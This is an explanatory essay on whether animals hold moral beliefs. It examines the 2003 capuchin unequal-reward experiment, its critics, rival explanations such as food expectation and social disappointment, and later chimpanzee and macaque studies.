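# Inferring moral beliefs from behaviour without language: capuchin monkeys, unequal rewards and the limits of the method

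## What would it mean for an animal to believe that something is unfair?

A capuchin monkey that has learned to trade a token for a slice of cucumber often stops trading, or throws the cucumber away, once it sees the monkey beside it get a grape for the same trade. Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal, primatologists at Emory University, reported this in *Monkeys reject unequal pay* (2003), and people have argued since about whether it means the monkeys have a sense of fairness.

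That argument is part of a larger one about whether only humans have a sense of right and wrong, as nearly all Western philosophers have assumed. According to *Animal Normativity* (2026), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this assumption has been seriously challenged only in recent decades, as research found richer social lives and emotions in other species than philosophers had been inclined to grant. The cucumber result attracts attention in this debate partly because the monkey that refuses the cucumber goes without food, even though it accepts cucumber when its neighbour gets the same.

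Brosnan and de Waal concluded from the refusal that capuchins respond negatively to unequal rewards, and that this supports an early evolutionary origin for the dislike of inequity. Scientific American reported on the day the paper came out that the findings suggested an innate sense of justice. Disliking a bad deal is very different from having a sense of justice, and most of the confusion about the capuchins comes from treating them as the same.

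### Four claims about the monkey

Someone who says that the monkey minds the unfairness might mean any of four things, listed here roughly from least to most demanding.

1. The monkey reacts to what its partner gets.
2. The monkey dislikes having less than its partner.
3. The monkey expects others to treat it in a certain way, and protests when they do not.
4. The monkey judges the distribution wrong, and would do so if a third party were the victim.

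A human case makes the differences easier to see. *The Social Powers of Primates*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a talk in which de Waal showed the video of an indignant capuchin and then one that a mother had sent him. In it, her daughter has received half a cookie and her son a whole one. The girl wails and throws her half on the ground.

Suppose that only claim 1 is true of her, so that seeing her brother with a whole cookie changes how she behaves. Perhaps it made her think of whole cookies, and half a cookie now seems disappointing. She could react this way without comparing her share with his.

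If claim 2 is true, the gap itself bothers her. She would have happily eaten her half if he had also got a half, and she would feel a little better if he dropped his down a drain, even though she would gain nothing.

On claim 3, her complaint is about her mother, who normally gives her a whole cookie, or could easily have given her one today, but didn't. Her brother matters only because his cookie shows that whole cookies were available. She might have thrown her half on the ground even if he had been at school.

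Claim 4 is different in kind. She thinks this is a wrong way to divide cookies, and she would still think so if she had the whole cookie and he had the half, or if she saw a neighbour do the same to two children she had never met.

The tantrum looks the same in all four cases, and a real child may well be in several of these states at once.

These claims do not each build on the one before, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on animals discusses the "social disappointment" hypothesis, on which the animal protests because the experimenter treated it worse than it expected, whatever the partner received. If that is right, claim 3 is true of the monkeys, and the refusals do not support claim 1 or claim 2. A person can likewise judge a distribution wrong without minding her own small share of it. So an experiment that undermines claim 2 may not affect claim 3, and good evidence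 for claim 2 is not partial evidence for claim 4.

Brosnan and de Waal have generally not argued for the strongest reading. When they reviewed more than 35 studies of the subject, Emory University (2014) quoted de Waal as saying, "We don't think animals or humans are necessarily interested in fairness per se." He suggested that animals watch how rewards are divided because they are interested in keeping good relations, and that this sensitivity evolved because it protects cooperation. This is a sensible account of why such a reaction would evolve, but it does not show which of the four claims is true. Parental love may have evolved because it helps genes to spread, but parents still love their children. Similarly, a sensitivity to unequal shares that evolved because it protects cooperation could work through a simple dislike of having less or through a real judgement that something is wrong.

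### Less than a partner, and more

An animal faces disadvantageous inequity when it receives less than its partner, and advantageous inequity when it receives more. Inequity aversion is a negative response to an unequal distribution *because* it is unequal. Emory University defines it more loosely, as a negative reaction to unequal outcomes, which is closer to what an experimenter can record. But an animal can react badly to an unequal situation for reasons unrelated to the inequality. Much of the later dispute about the capuchins is over whether they were reacting to the inequality itself.

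The cucumber experiment concerns the monkey that gets less. Brosnan, in *The Evolution of Fairness*, holds that a true sense of fairness requires responding both when one receives less and when others do, and that these inequity studies address only the first. De Waal (2014), in *Natural normativity*, reported no sign so far that capuchins or other monkeys object to getting more. He thought the evidence was mounting that chimpanzees do, since some of them refused the better reward in one experiment.

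An animal's objection to getting more than its partner would not be enough to establish claim 4. Claim 2 alone could hardly explain the objection, since an animal that merely dislikes having less has no reason to object when it has more. But Brosnan and de Waal have themselves suggested that the animal with the larger share evens things out to avoid trouble with a partner it needs. An animal could do this without believing that the unequal shares were unfair, just as a person might split a restaurant bill evenly only to avoid a scene.

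### Preference, expectation, norm and moral belief

The four claims rest on four notions that ordinary talk runs together.

A **preference** is a disposition to choose one outcome over another, and it does not imply that the outcome is right. Someone can prefer tea to coffee without thinking that coffee drinkers are making a mistake. Claim 2 ascribes to the monkey a preference about how its share compares with its neighbour's.

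**Expectation** is the ambiguous term. A passenger who expects the train at nine is making a prediction, while a host who expects guests to wipe their feet is making something closer to a demand. *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, by Bicchieri and Sontuoso, draws this distinction for humans. On Cristina Bicchieri's account, people prefer to conform to a social norm provided they believe both that others will conform (an empirical expectation) and that others think people ought to (a normative one). A prediction is enough for claim 3, as long as it is about how another individual will behave towards the animal. Memory and disappointment could then produce the protest. If the monkey's expectation is more like the host's, claim 3 is much closer to claim 4, although it still concerns only the monkey's own treatment.

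A **social norm** is a standard of behaviour that a community maintains, for instance by sanctioning those who depart from it. Regular behaviour alone is not enough. Everybody runs for shelter in a rainstorm, but this isn't a norm because nobody has to enforce it. A group can have a norm without any of its members thinking about right and wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on animals gives the example of Mormon crickets, which march in swarms and eat the ones that fail to march. This counts as a norm on one recent account, which requires only a pattern of conformity that the community's own sanctions or rewards keep in place, but few people would conclude that the crickets disapprove of those that don't march. Fitzpatrick's *Chimpanzee normativity* asks whether chimpanzees have something richer, a "sense of normativity", which is the ability to internalise and enforce such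 rules and to evaluate others' behaviour by them.

A **moral belief** is a state that represents an act or a distribution as right or wrong, and not merely as welcome or unwelcome. De Waal draws on the philosopher Edvard Westermarck, who thought that moral emotions differ from ordinary ones in being disinterested, apparently impartial and general. Anger at how someone has treated me is an ordinary emotion. De Waal writes that it becomes a moral judgement only when it concerns how anyone in those circumstances ought to be treated. Adam Smith made much the same point by asking how an impartial spectator would see the matter.

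This is a lower bar than it may seem, because "anyone" need not include everyone in the world. *The Definition of Morality*, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that the moralities people actually hold often favour their own group, and that such a morality may not be impartial at all. A capuchin that objected when another member of its troop was treated unfairly, but did not care what happened to strangers, could still satisfy claim 4, because its objection would not depend on being the victim itself.

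Moral beliefs also differ from beliefs about convention, at least on a view that the psychologist Elliot Turiel did much to establish. Whether it is correct to eat with a fork or with chopsticks depends on local custom, and would change if the custom did. Hitting someone seems wrong whatever the custom is, and people explain why by talking about harm, rights or justice. Not all psychologists accept that the distinction is this sharp. It matters less for the capuchins than the distinction between a wish and a judgement, because nobody has shown that they hold beliefs of either kind, conventional or moral. Whether a creature could hold a moral belief without language is a separate dispute.

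De Waal is about as sympathetic to animal minds as any scientist in this debate, yet he leaves claim 4 open. He defines normativity as adherence to an ideal or standard, which makes it very common. Even a spider meets the definition when it repairs a torn web until it works again. He thinks primates do something similar with their relationships when they reconcile after fights or protest at unequal shares. But he allows that they may do this without normative judgement, rating behaviour by whether it serves their goals and never as right or wrong. He says it is unknown whether they have any feeling of "ought".

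### "Moral" is not a compliment

In 1996 a gorilla called Binti Jua, at Brookfield Zoo in Illinois, cradled an unconscious three-year-old boy who had fallen into her enclosure and kept the other gorillas away until the keepers came. The American Legion gave her a medal. Stories like this encourage people to confuse the question of whether animals are moral with the separate question of whether they are good.

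Philosophers use the word "morality" in two senses. In the normative sense, it is the correct or best justified code of conduct, which all rational people would endorse under suitable conditions. In the descriptive sense, it is the code that a group or person actually accepts, whether or not it is a good one. One can describe the morality of the ancient Greeks, including their acceptance of slavery, without approving of it. In this report, "moral belief" has the descriptive sense. A monkey would hold a moral belief, though a bad one, if it thought low-ranking animals ought to eat last and was outraged on behalf of any superior whose turn an inferior had taken. Conversely, a gorilla might rescue a child out of maternal habit alone, without any belief about what anyone ought to do.

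The second case also shows why kind or fair-looking behaviour is not enough to establish that an animal has beliefs about fairness, because a machine with no mind could hand out equal portions.

### From behaviour to mind

Nobody can observe a belief directly, so researchers have to infer it from behaviour. They start with something the animal does and propose a state of mind that would produce it. Then they list the other things that would produce it just as well, and look for a situation in which the rival explanations predict different behaviour.

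In 1964, researchers found that rhesus monkeys would go without food after learning that taking it gave another monkey an electric shock. They may have cared about the other monkey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on animals raises another possibility, that they found its reaction to the shock more unpleasant than hunger. Both hypotheses predict the fasting, so observing more of it cannot show which is right. Giving the hungry monkey a screen that it could pull across to block out the other animal, without sparing that animal the shock, might distinguish them. A monkey that wants only to escape the commotion should pull the screen and eat, while one that cares should go on fasting, provided it understands that the shocks continue.

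The general point has a simple mathematical form. Let A and B be two rival hypotheses about the animal, and let R be the refusal. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\frac{P(A \mid R)}{P(B \mid R)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(R \mid A)}{P(R \mid B)}$$

The last fraction compares how probable the refusal is under each hypothesis. If a monkey that only dislikes having less would refuse the cucumber 60% of the time, and so would a monkey that judges the distribution wrong (both figures are invented), the fraction is 1 and the refusal doesn't change the odds between the two hypotheses. Repeating the test with a hundred more monkeys would make us more certain that capuchins refuse cucumber, but it wouldn't help us tell why.

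It is fairly easy to think of tests that would help with the girl and her cookie. If she gets half a cookie while her brother is out of the house and still throws it, her brother's share was not the cause, and a broken expectation about her mother becomes more likely. If she gets the whole cookie and he gets half, claim 2 predicts that she will be content. If she watches two other children get unequal shares, claim 4 is the only one of the four under which she would have any reason to object.

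Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues studied that last kind of situation in chimpanzees. They looked at how uninvolved bystanders respond to possible violations of a norm, because a victim may be protesting only the harm to its own interests. Bystanders are the right place to look for evidence of claim 4, but their behaviour is hard to interpret whether or not they protest. A bystander might scream because the noise upsets it or because the victim is an ally, and then its protest would be no more moral than the victim's. A bystander that sits still may disapprove but prefer to stay out of it, as people often do.

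## What happened in the capuchin experiment of 2003?

Brosnan got the idea for the experiment as a graduate student, while feeding peanuts to a group of capuchins. She described the scene in an interview published in *Revisiting Brosnan and de Waal 2003* (Sridhar, 2020). She was holding a peanut just out of reach of the dominant male, Ozzie, to keep him away while the others ate. Ozzie ran indoors, came back with a piece of monkey chow and pushed it through the fence at her. When that failed, he tried an orange peel and then a quarter of an orange, and she gave him the peanut in return for the quarter. Brosnan was fairly sure that Ozzie would have picked the orange if offered a choice between the two, and she wondered whether he wanted the peanut because the others were getting them.

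Ozzie's offer doesn't show much, because he could easily have fetched more orange from inside. Brosnan wanted to test the idea properly, but it never became part of her dissertation, partly because some of her committee thought monkeys would obviously care what others got and some thought they obviously wouldn't.

### Four conditions

Two capuchins sat side by side in a test chamber with a mesh partition between them. Brosnan gave one of them a small piece of granite and held out her palm. If the monkey put the stone in her hand within a minute, she gave it food from a transparent bowl that both monkeys could see. The food was either a quarter of a cucumber slice or a grape. All the capuchins chose grape over cucumber at least 90% of the time, but they readily traded for cucumber when nothing better was available. Refusing cucumber would have meant very little if they had already disliked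 it.

Five females, called Bias, Georgia, Nancy, Lulu and Winnie, completed the study. Each had the same female partner throughout, and the two took turns, with the partner going first, until each had been given 25 chances to trade. Brosnan and de Waal ran every condition twice, on different days, so the data for each condition come from 250 chances to trade but only five animals.

In the equality test, both monkeys traded for cucumber, which gave a baseline. In the inequality test, the partner traded for a grape while the subject (the monkey whose behaviour the experimenters measured) still traded for cucumber.

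The other two conditions were controls. In the effort control, Brosnan handed the partner a grape, and the subject then had to trade for cucumber. If monkeys compare effort as well as rewards, they should object more to this than to the inequality test. In the food control, there was no partner. Brosnan put a grape where the partner normally sat, and the subject then traded for cucumber. This was meant to separate the effect of seeing a grape from the effect of seeing another monkey get one. Taking the grapes away would have been too disruptive, so they piled up, and by the end of a session the subject sat next to 25 grapes it couldn't reach.

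### What the monkeys did

Brosnan and de Waal counted a trade as failed if the monkey did not hand back the stone, or handed it back but then would not take or eat the food. Their paper shows the failure rates for the four conditions only in a bar chart, but an Emory University press release, *Yerkes Researchers First to Recognize Sense of Fairness in Nonhuman Primates*, gives the percentages of completed trades.

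| Condition | Partner | Grapes in view? | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Trades for cucumber | No | 95% |
| Inequality | Trades for a grape | Yes | 60% |
| Effort control | Gets a grape for nothing | Yes | 20% |
| Food control | Absent | Yes | 55% |

The differences between conditions are far too large to be noise, even with five animals. The overall test gave F(3,16) = 25.78, P < 0.001. An F value compares the spread of the condition averages with the variation among monkeys within each condition, and should be near 1 if the conditions make no difference.

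Monkeys withheld the stone in 45.4% of the failures and refused the food in the other 54.6%. Withholding the stone was unusual, since in two years of bartering they had failed to return one less than 5% of the time. Refusing the food was even stranger, because the monkey had already returned the stone and the cucumber was there to eat. They often threw the stone or the food out of the chamber, and according to CBS News' *Even Monkeys Believe In Fair Play*, they sometimes gave the cucumber to the monkey that was getting the grapes.

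Arab News' *Monkeys Know Life Isn't Fair, and It's Not Just Sour Grapes* reported that they showed no emotional reaction towards their partners but ignored the scientist, and quoted Brosnan: "They knew I was the source of the inequality." The girl with half a cookie might likewise have ignored her mother for the afternoon, whether she minded that her brother got more or only that she didn't get a whole cookie.

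The subjects reacted most strongly in the effort control, where they saw another monkey get a grape without trading for it. They refused about 20 of 25 trades. This is consistent with monkeys comparing effort as well as reward, but there is a simpler explanation: a monkey may see less point in trading when it has just seen another get a grape for nothing.

Another result is hard to reconcile with the fairness interpretation. When the monkeys did hand over the stone, they did so fastest in the inequality test, faster even than in the baseline test, where both animals got cucumber. One might expect an aggrieved monkey to be slower. Brosnan and de Waal called the result hard to interpret, but thought it ruled out the possibility that the sight of grapes had merely excited or distracted the monkeys. Grapes were also in view in the two control conditions, and there the monkeys were slower than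 baseline. Brosnan has measured speed in every study since and told Sridhar that she has found no consistent pattern, so the 2003 result may well have been a fluke.

The second problem is that males showed no effect. Brosnan and de Waal included five males in preliminary tests of equality and inequality, but only the females responded to the difference, so the full study used females alone. They acknowledged that the sample was too small for a firm comparison, but cited other evidence that female capuchins pay closer attention to the value of goods and services. Later work found no difference between the sexes, and Brosnan now attributes the original difference to small samples. That is probably right, but the sample of females was just as small. The researchers had also already seen these five females react to inequality, so the full study was better evidence that the behaviour was stable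 in those animals than that it is common among capuchins.

### Grapes with nobody to eat them

The food control is the most important condition for interpreting the experiment. With no partner in the chamber, the monkeys still refused nearly half of their trades, slightly more than when a partner was getting the grapes. The simplest interpretation is that most of the effect came from the grapes themselves rather than from a partner receiving them.

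Brosnan and de Waal did consider this. They knew from work since the 1920s that a monkey may refuse poor food when it expects something better. But a monkey in their study had received only cucumber during the session, so its recent experience gave it no reason to expect a grape. If expectations were involved, they reasoned, these must have come from the grapes that the monkey could see but not have. To find out whether it mattered that another monkey was getting those grapes, they then looked at how refusals changed within a session.

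Brosnan and de Waal compared each monkey's first 15 trades with its last 10. Refusals fell over the session in the food control, as if the monkeys were settling for cucumber, but rose when a partner was present. They took this to suggest that the monkeys' expectations depended on seeing a partner receive or eat the grapes, not just on the grapes being there.

The statistics behind this are thin. The test that they used looks at whether each monkey's refusals went up or down, and by how much compared with the other monkeys' changes. If nothing systematic is going on, each of the five is as likely to go up as down, which makes 2⁵ = 32 equally likely patterns. The most extreme result possible is that all five go the same way, and there are two ways for that to happen:

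$$P_{\min} = \frac{2}{2^5} = 0.0625$$

Even if all five monkeys change in the same direction, P = 0.06, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The food control reached this limit because all five refused less towards the end, and the effort control reached it because all five refused more. In the inequality test, where the partner did the same work for a better reward, refusals rose with a P value of 0.18, which is consistent with four monkeys refusing more towards the end and one refusing less. Refusals also rose slightly in the equality test, where neither monkey got a better reward (P = 0.25).

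The pattern may still be real, because five animals were too few to produce a significant result on this test, however they behaved. But the experiment is about inequity only if the partner affected the monkeys' behaviour, and the evidence for that was a trend that was weakest in the condition that gave the paper its title.

The food control also differed from the inequality test in more than one way. Capuchins are very social, and in this condition the subject was alone. Brosnan and de Waal themselves remarked that being alone may have made it easier to adjust to the poorer food. The grapes also piled up in the empty compartment, whereas a partner would have eaten them one by one.

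### From the paper to the newspapers

In *Monkeys reject unequal pay*, Brosnan and de Waal concluded with little hedging that inequity aversion has an early origin, but they were far more careful about why the monkeys reacted. They wrote that their data could not settle the precise motivations, and that one possibility was that social emotions guide monkeys as they guide people. They ended by suggesting that tolerant, food-sharing species may hold emotionally charged expectations about how others divide rewards. They used the phrase "sense of fairness" only for humans.

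The university and the press described the result in stronger terms than the paper did. Emory University announced in its headline that its researchers were the first to recognise a sense of fairness in nonhuman primates, and Science News' *Unfair Trade* opened in much the same way. Brosnan gave about 60 interviews in roughly a week, which she attributes partly to a slow news week. She told Sridhar that many people took the result to mean that monkeys have a sense of fairness, and that the authors had never claimed this. That is true of the paper, but harder to reconcile with the Los Angeles Times' *Sense of Fair Play Found in Monkeys*, which quoted her as saying, "It's the first time a sense of fairness has been found in any nonhuman."

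She was more guarded with CBS News, saying that she couldn't really know what the monkeys felt. She added that the monkey with the grape had not reacted at all, which probably meant that there was still "a lot of difference between their sense of fairness and ours", though even this comparison assumes that monkeys have a sense of fairness.

Other scientists were interested, but not all were convinced. Ernst Fehr, an economist whose theory of inequity aversion Brosnan and de Waal had drawn on, told Science News that the finding was very important. The primatologist Joan Silk found it puzzling that monkeys in laboratories cooperate with unrelated partners when there is very little evidence that they do so in nature. Charles Janson, who studies capuchins, suggested to CBS News that the monkeys had learned the behaviour in captivity. Brosnan replied that animals learn what earns them rewards,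 and that refusing to trade had earned these monkeys less food. That is a good answer for the test itself, but a captive monkey may have learned long before the test that making a fuss at a human gets results, as it did when Ozzie got his peanut.

Commentators soon drew political lessons from the experiment. Bertram (2003), in *The genealogy of morals*, discussed a New York Times article with a headline on what monkeys could teach humans about making America fairer. He thought it odd to look to monkeys for this, because nothing our evolutionary relatives do can justify a moral principle. He also repeated the writer Radley Balko's point that a monkey with a real commitment to fairness ought to turn down the grape. One of his readers suggested that the monkey might just have learned that a pebble was worth more than it had thought, which made cucumber a poor trade.

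Most people now know the experiment from a video that de Waal showed in a 2011 TED talk, in which a capuchin hurls her cucumber back at the experimenter. That video was filmed after the 2003 study. In the talk, which the British Council has transcribed, de Waal explains that his team had recently filmed monkeys that had never done the task, thinking that they might react more strongly, and that they did. Brosnan has identified the thrower as Lance, who was not one of the original five. De Waal compared the scene to the Wall Street protests, and Nautilus' *Was the Golden Rule Born in the Mind of a Monkey?* (2014) described how people had come to use the clip in arguments about economic inequality. Opinion has since divided sharply, but even *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, a later meta-analysis, ranks the study and its video among the most famous in all of animal behaviour.

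### Wynne's objection

In 2004 the psychologist Clive Wynne argued that the study's data did not support its conclusion. Fletcher (2008), in *Attending to the Outcome of Others*, presents Wynne's argument with the figures. The monkeys refused to trade on 43% of trials when a partner was getting grapes, and on 49% when the grapes were going into an empty compartment. (The press release implies 40% and 45%, which lead to the same comparison.) When the compartment is empty, no other monkey is getting a better reward, so there is no inequity. If the monkeys refuse just as often without inequity as with it, their refusals are poor evidence that they mind it.

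Braeuer (2009) reports that Wynne also criticised the baseline, because no grapes were in view during the equality test. The inequality test therefore changed two things at once: the partner got better food, and the subject could see better food. Either change could have made the monkey reject its cucumber. In an example from Nautilus, a toddler may push away a slice of apple when a full candy jar is on the table, and nobody would call this a protest against unfairness.

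Brosnan and de Waal answered that Wynne was looking at the wrong data. They agreed that the overall refusal rates supported no conclusion about the food control, but said they had never used them for that purpose. They had based their claim on how refusals changed within sessions. In a new analysis, they fitted a straight line to the refusals across trials in each condition and compared the slopes. Refusals fell in the food control and rose in the inequality test and the effort control, and this time the difference was significant (F(2,69) = 28.71, P < 0.001).

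The new analysis is better than the old one at showing that something changed over a session, but it is weaker than it looks. Its 69 degrees of freedom suggest that the data points were trials, not monkeys. Three conditions of 25 trials make 75 data points, and fitting a slope and a starting level to each condition uses up six, leaving 69. Analysing trials gives a clearer picture of how these five animals behaved, but it doesn't add any animals. Successive trials are also not independent, because a monkey that has just thrown its cucumber is likely to be in the same mood a minute later. The F value shows only that the three slopes are not all equal. A steep rise in the effort control and a fall in the food control would be enough to produce it, even if the inequality test showed little change.

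Suppose, though, that the slopes are real and would appear in other capuchins. Brosnan and de Waal concluded from the slopes that the monkeys distinguish between good food that another monkey is eating and good food that is merely visible. This is claim 1, that the monkey reacts to what its partner gets. It might react because it dislikes having less, or because a neighbour noisily eating grapes constantly reminds it of grapes.

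In their reply, Brosnan and de Waal wrote that they had been looking for evolutionary precursors of the human response to inequality, not trying to show that capuchins respond as humans do. The precursor they had mainly studied was a tendency to react when another individual gets a better reward for the same task. They were also answering a separate objection from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who had pointed out that a monkey that refuses its cucumber only makes the outcome more unequal.

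By 2016 Brosnan could point to later experiments with better controls. In one, two monkeys sat side by side and both saw the good food but got the poor food. She told Sridhar that these experiments had confirmed that capuchins respond differently when a partner gets the better reward. But she thought the underlying mechanism was the same, with the monkey seeing something better, getting frustrated and responding, whether the better reward was lying there or had gone to its partner.

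## What else could make an animal refuse the smaller reward?

Brosnan's later view of the mechanism leaves open how much the partner matters. Three explanations of the refusals don't involve inequity aversion. The monkey may have expected better food, it may have recently eaten better food, or it may have been reacting to the person handing out the food, who could have given it a grape and didn't.

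### Expecting something better

According to the food expectation hypothesis, an animal refuses poor food because seeing better food made it expect to get that food. Wynne explained the capuchins' refusals this way, and Dubreuil, Gentile and Visalberghi tested his explanation in *Are capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella) inequity averse?* (2006). Their capuchins refused poor food most often when the better food piled up in view. When a partner received and ate the better food, the capuchins behaved as they did in the control condition. Dubreuil and colleagues concluded that the monkeys were frustrated at seeing food they couldn't have, and that watching a partner eat made them more willing to accept poor food.

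Bräuer, Call and Tomasello (2006), in *Are apes really inequity averse?*, proposed that the animal expects good food because it has seen another animal get some. Similarly, a person who passes people eating free ice cream will expect some when she reaches the front of the queue, and will be annoyed to get a leaflet instead. She need not resent the people eating ice cream, because seeing them only led her to expect some.

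Oberliessen and Kalenscher (2019), in *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals*, argue that this version already involves social comparison, since the animal's expectation depends on what another individual got. This version does imply claim 1, that the animal reacts to what its partner gets. But social comparison means measuring one's own treatment against someone else's, and an animal can learn from its partner that grapes are available without doing that. This version also predicts that animals will refuse more food when a partner is getting something better, but the apes that Bräuer and colleagues tested refused less.

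In a frustration effect, also known as a contrast effect, an animal refuses cucumber because it is worse than the grapes it recently ate, regardless of what any other animal gets. The 2003 experiment was open to this explanation because the same capuchins served as subjects in some sessions and partners in others, so a monkey that could earn only cucumber in one session might have earned grapes in an earlier one.

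Oberliessen and Kalenscher describe an experiment in which one capuchin in each pair always got cucumber, while its partner got grapes in some phases and cucumber in others. The capuchins that always got cucumber rejected it no more often when their partners got grapes. But once the partners were used to grapes, they rejected cucumber more often than the monkeys that had only ever got cucumber.

This looks like good evidence for frustration, but the monkeys didn't have to work for their food, and there is some evidence that animals mind unequal rewards more when they have worked for them. Brosnan and de Waal also re-analysed part of their 2003 data and found no sign that earlier grapes had affected refusals. *Does inequity aversion depend on a frustration effect?* (Addessi and Visalberghi, 2009) describes a later experiment with tokens, in which neither the neighbour's reward nor the capuchins'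 own earlier rewards made any difference to them. So frustration has been about as hard to reproduce in capuchins as inequity aversion.

### The person with the food

Engelmann, Clift and colleagues (2017) proposed the social disappointment hypothesis in *Social disappointment explains chimpanzees' behaviour in the inequity aversion task*. Under this hypothesis, the animal compares how the experimenter treats it with how she could have treated it, regardless of what food its partner gets.

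Oberliessen and Kalenscher object that this explanation is not particularly simple, because the animal has to realise that the experimenter could have done better. They also point out that a disappointed animal may still feel unfairly treated. Both points seem right, but the second depends on an ambiguity in "unfairly". The girl with half a cookie may feel that her mother has treated her badly (claim 3) or that she has got less than someone else (claim 2), and people call both unfair.

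Social disappointment also may not apply to every species. McGetrick and Range (2018) report in *Inequity aversion in dogs* that dogs that got no reward kept working longer when alone than when a dog beside them was getting rewards. A dog disappointed only in the experimenter should have given up equally soon in both cases.

Engelmann and colleagues tested these explanations against each other by varying whether a human or a machine handed out the food and whether the animal had a partner or was alone. The animal could always see the better food but always got the worse. The table shows how often each explanation predicts that the animal will refuse.

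| Hypothesis | Human, partner | Human, no partner | Machine, partner | Machine, no partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion | More | Less | More | Less |
| Food expectation | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Frustration | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Social disappointment | More | More | Less | Less |

The predictions for food expectation assume that seeing good food is enough to make an animal expect it. If an animal instead expects good food because it has seen a partner get some, it should refuse more often when it has a partner. Inequity aversion predicts the same thing, so this design cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

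The table also treats inequity aversion as a plain dislike of having less, which should be just as strong when a machine is responsible. A moral judgement would probably depend on who or what was responsible, since few people think a vending machine has wronged them, even when it annoys them. An animal that thought unequal treatment was wrong might therefore refuse most when a partner was getting more and a human was to blame.

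### Nine chimpanzees

Engelmann and colleagues tested nine chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo. A chimpanzee first pulled a tool out of a slot, then watched the experimenter put a piece of the worse food on a table in front of it and drop a piece of the better food into a trap. If it pushed the tool into another hole, it could take the food from the table. When there was a partner, the partner had just done the same thing and got the better food. When there was no partner, the experimenter still put the better food on the empty side of the table. In the machine condition, the experimenter pulled ropes from outside the room, and the food fell into place from tilting platforms.

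A trial counted as a refusal if the chimpanzee had not used the tool within 30 seconds. The chimpanzees refused on 26.1% of trials with the human and 2.4% with the machine. With the human, they refused more often when they were alone than when a partner was getting the better food (P < 0.001), while the partner made no difference with the machine.

Social disappointment predicts the large effect of the human, but neither food hypothesis does. This effect supports claim 3, that the animal expects others to treat it in a certain way. The effect of the partner was the opposite of what inequity aversion predicts. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that seeing another chimpanzee eat sets off competition for food, which makes it harder to refuse food.

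If that is right, though, competition with the partner might have made the chimpanzees more willing to eat while the inequality made them less willing, and the experiment would have shown only the net effect. Separating the two effects would require a condition in which the partner gets the same poor food, but Engelmann and colleagues did not include one.

The sample is also a problem. Each chimpanzee dealt with only one kind of distributor, so the human and machine groups were made up of different animals, with only four or five in each if the chimpanzees were split as evenly as possible. The human group's average refusal rate of 26.1% could mean that every chimpanzee in it refused about a quarter of the time, or that one or two refused most of the time.

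Social disappointment doesn't easily explain another result. The chimpanzees could also put their tool into a second apparatus, which always gave them a piece of the worse food. A chimpanzee that was disappointed in the experimenter might be expected to use this apparatus more when a human distributed the food, because it could turn down the experimenter's offer and still get food. The researchers found no significant effect of either the distributor or the partner on how often the chimpanzees used it.

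Chimpanzees might also refuse because humans sometimes give in. A chimpanzee would then keep the tool when a human is there but not bother to do so with a machine, which never gives in. Engelmann and colleagues think this unlikely because the chimpanzees put so little pressure on the experimenter. They threw the tool out of the room on fewer than 2% of trials and hardly ever begged. Mostly they kept or dropped the tool and went to sit in a corner. The chimpanzees that Bräuer and colleagues tested in 2006 had begged openly, so chimpanzees do know how to beg.

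Guillaume Dezecache, who studies wild chimpanzees, was not convinced. In ICCI's *Do chimpanzees really care about equity?* (2017), an online discussion of the experiment, he argued that captive chimpanzees have probably learned that they can influence people but not machines. They may also be used to experiments in which they get something wrong and wait for another chance. If so, he thought, they should start to protest only towards the end, once they realised that nothing better was coming. Engelmann and colleagues found no significant change in refusals over trials or sessions, which doesn't fit this prediction very well.

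Dezecache also suspected that children would accept unequal treatment from a machine but not from a person, which wouldn't show that they lack a sense of fairness. Engelmann replied that children from about the age of three would probably also protest more when a partner was present, which the chimpanzees did not. I think this reply is right, but it means that the case against the fairness explanation depends on the comparison between having a partner and being alone. The much larger difference between the human and the machine adds little support.

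Engelmann's account of social disappointment makes the disappointment harder to distinguish from an attempt to influence the experimenter. He suggested in the discussion that a chimpanzee refuses to signal to a social partner that it is unhappy with how it is being treated, and perhaps that it is willing to cooperate with someone else instead. Such a signal is useful mainly because it may change what the partner does. He added that the few active protests had all come from higher-ranking chimpanzees. Perhaps low-ranking ones can't safely make a fuss, and sitting in a corner may be their way of applying pressure. The refusals support claim 3 only if the chimpanzee expected better treatment from the human, but a chimpanzee in the habit of holding out until people give in could refuse without expecting that.

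### Macaques, and a partner with the same poor food

In *Social disappointment and partner presence affect long-tailed macaque refusal behaviour* (2023), Titchener, Thiriau and colleagues describe a similar experiment with twelve monkeys at the German Primate Center in Göttingen. When a monkey pulled a lever, a conveyor belt brought it a piece of food. A human put the food on the belt for seven of the monkeys, and a machine did so for the other five.

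| Distributor | Median refusals with a partner | Median refusals alone |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 16.7% | 25% |
| Machine | 0% | 4.2% |

The pattern resembles the one in the chimpanzees, with more refusals when a human distributed the rewards and, if anything, fewer when a partner was present, but the statistics are less clear. The partner's effect may have depended on the distributor, but the evidence for this was only a trend (P = 0.075). In a simpler model without this interaction, the distributor had a clear effect (P = 0.003) and the partner did not.

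The macaques also pulled the lever faster when they had a partner, after a median of 2.26 seconds compared with 3.4 seconds without one. Titchener and colleagues take this as a sign of food competition or social facilitation, the tendency of animals to do more of something, such as eating, in company. They conclude that the best explanation for the refusals is disappointment in the human combined with one or both of these effects.

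They also added a condition that the chimpanzee experiment lacked, in which a partner got the same poor food as the subject. Better food was still on display, so a monkey that was disappointed in the human for holding it back should have gone on refusing. But the monkeys rarely refused with either distributor. This fits inequity aversion, because both monkeys got the same food. It doesn't fit social disappointment, at least in its simple form, or the idea that seeing better food is enough to cause refusals.

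Titchener and colleagues suggest another explanation, that monkeys in the equal condition may not have seen good food as something the human might give them, because she only ever reached for the poor food. In the unequal condition, she reached for the partner's good food on every round. Social disappointment could then still be correct, but it would be harder to distinguish from food expectation, because both would depend on whether the monkey had seen someone hand out good food.

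The equal condition always came last, and only ten of the twelve monkeys were still available for it. They might have got used to poor food by then, although refusals had shown no sign of falling over the earlier sessions. If the partner's poorer food stopped the refusals, the result supports claim 1. It would not show that the monkeys had minded having less, because they might only have learned from the partner's good food what was on offer.

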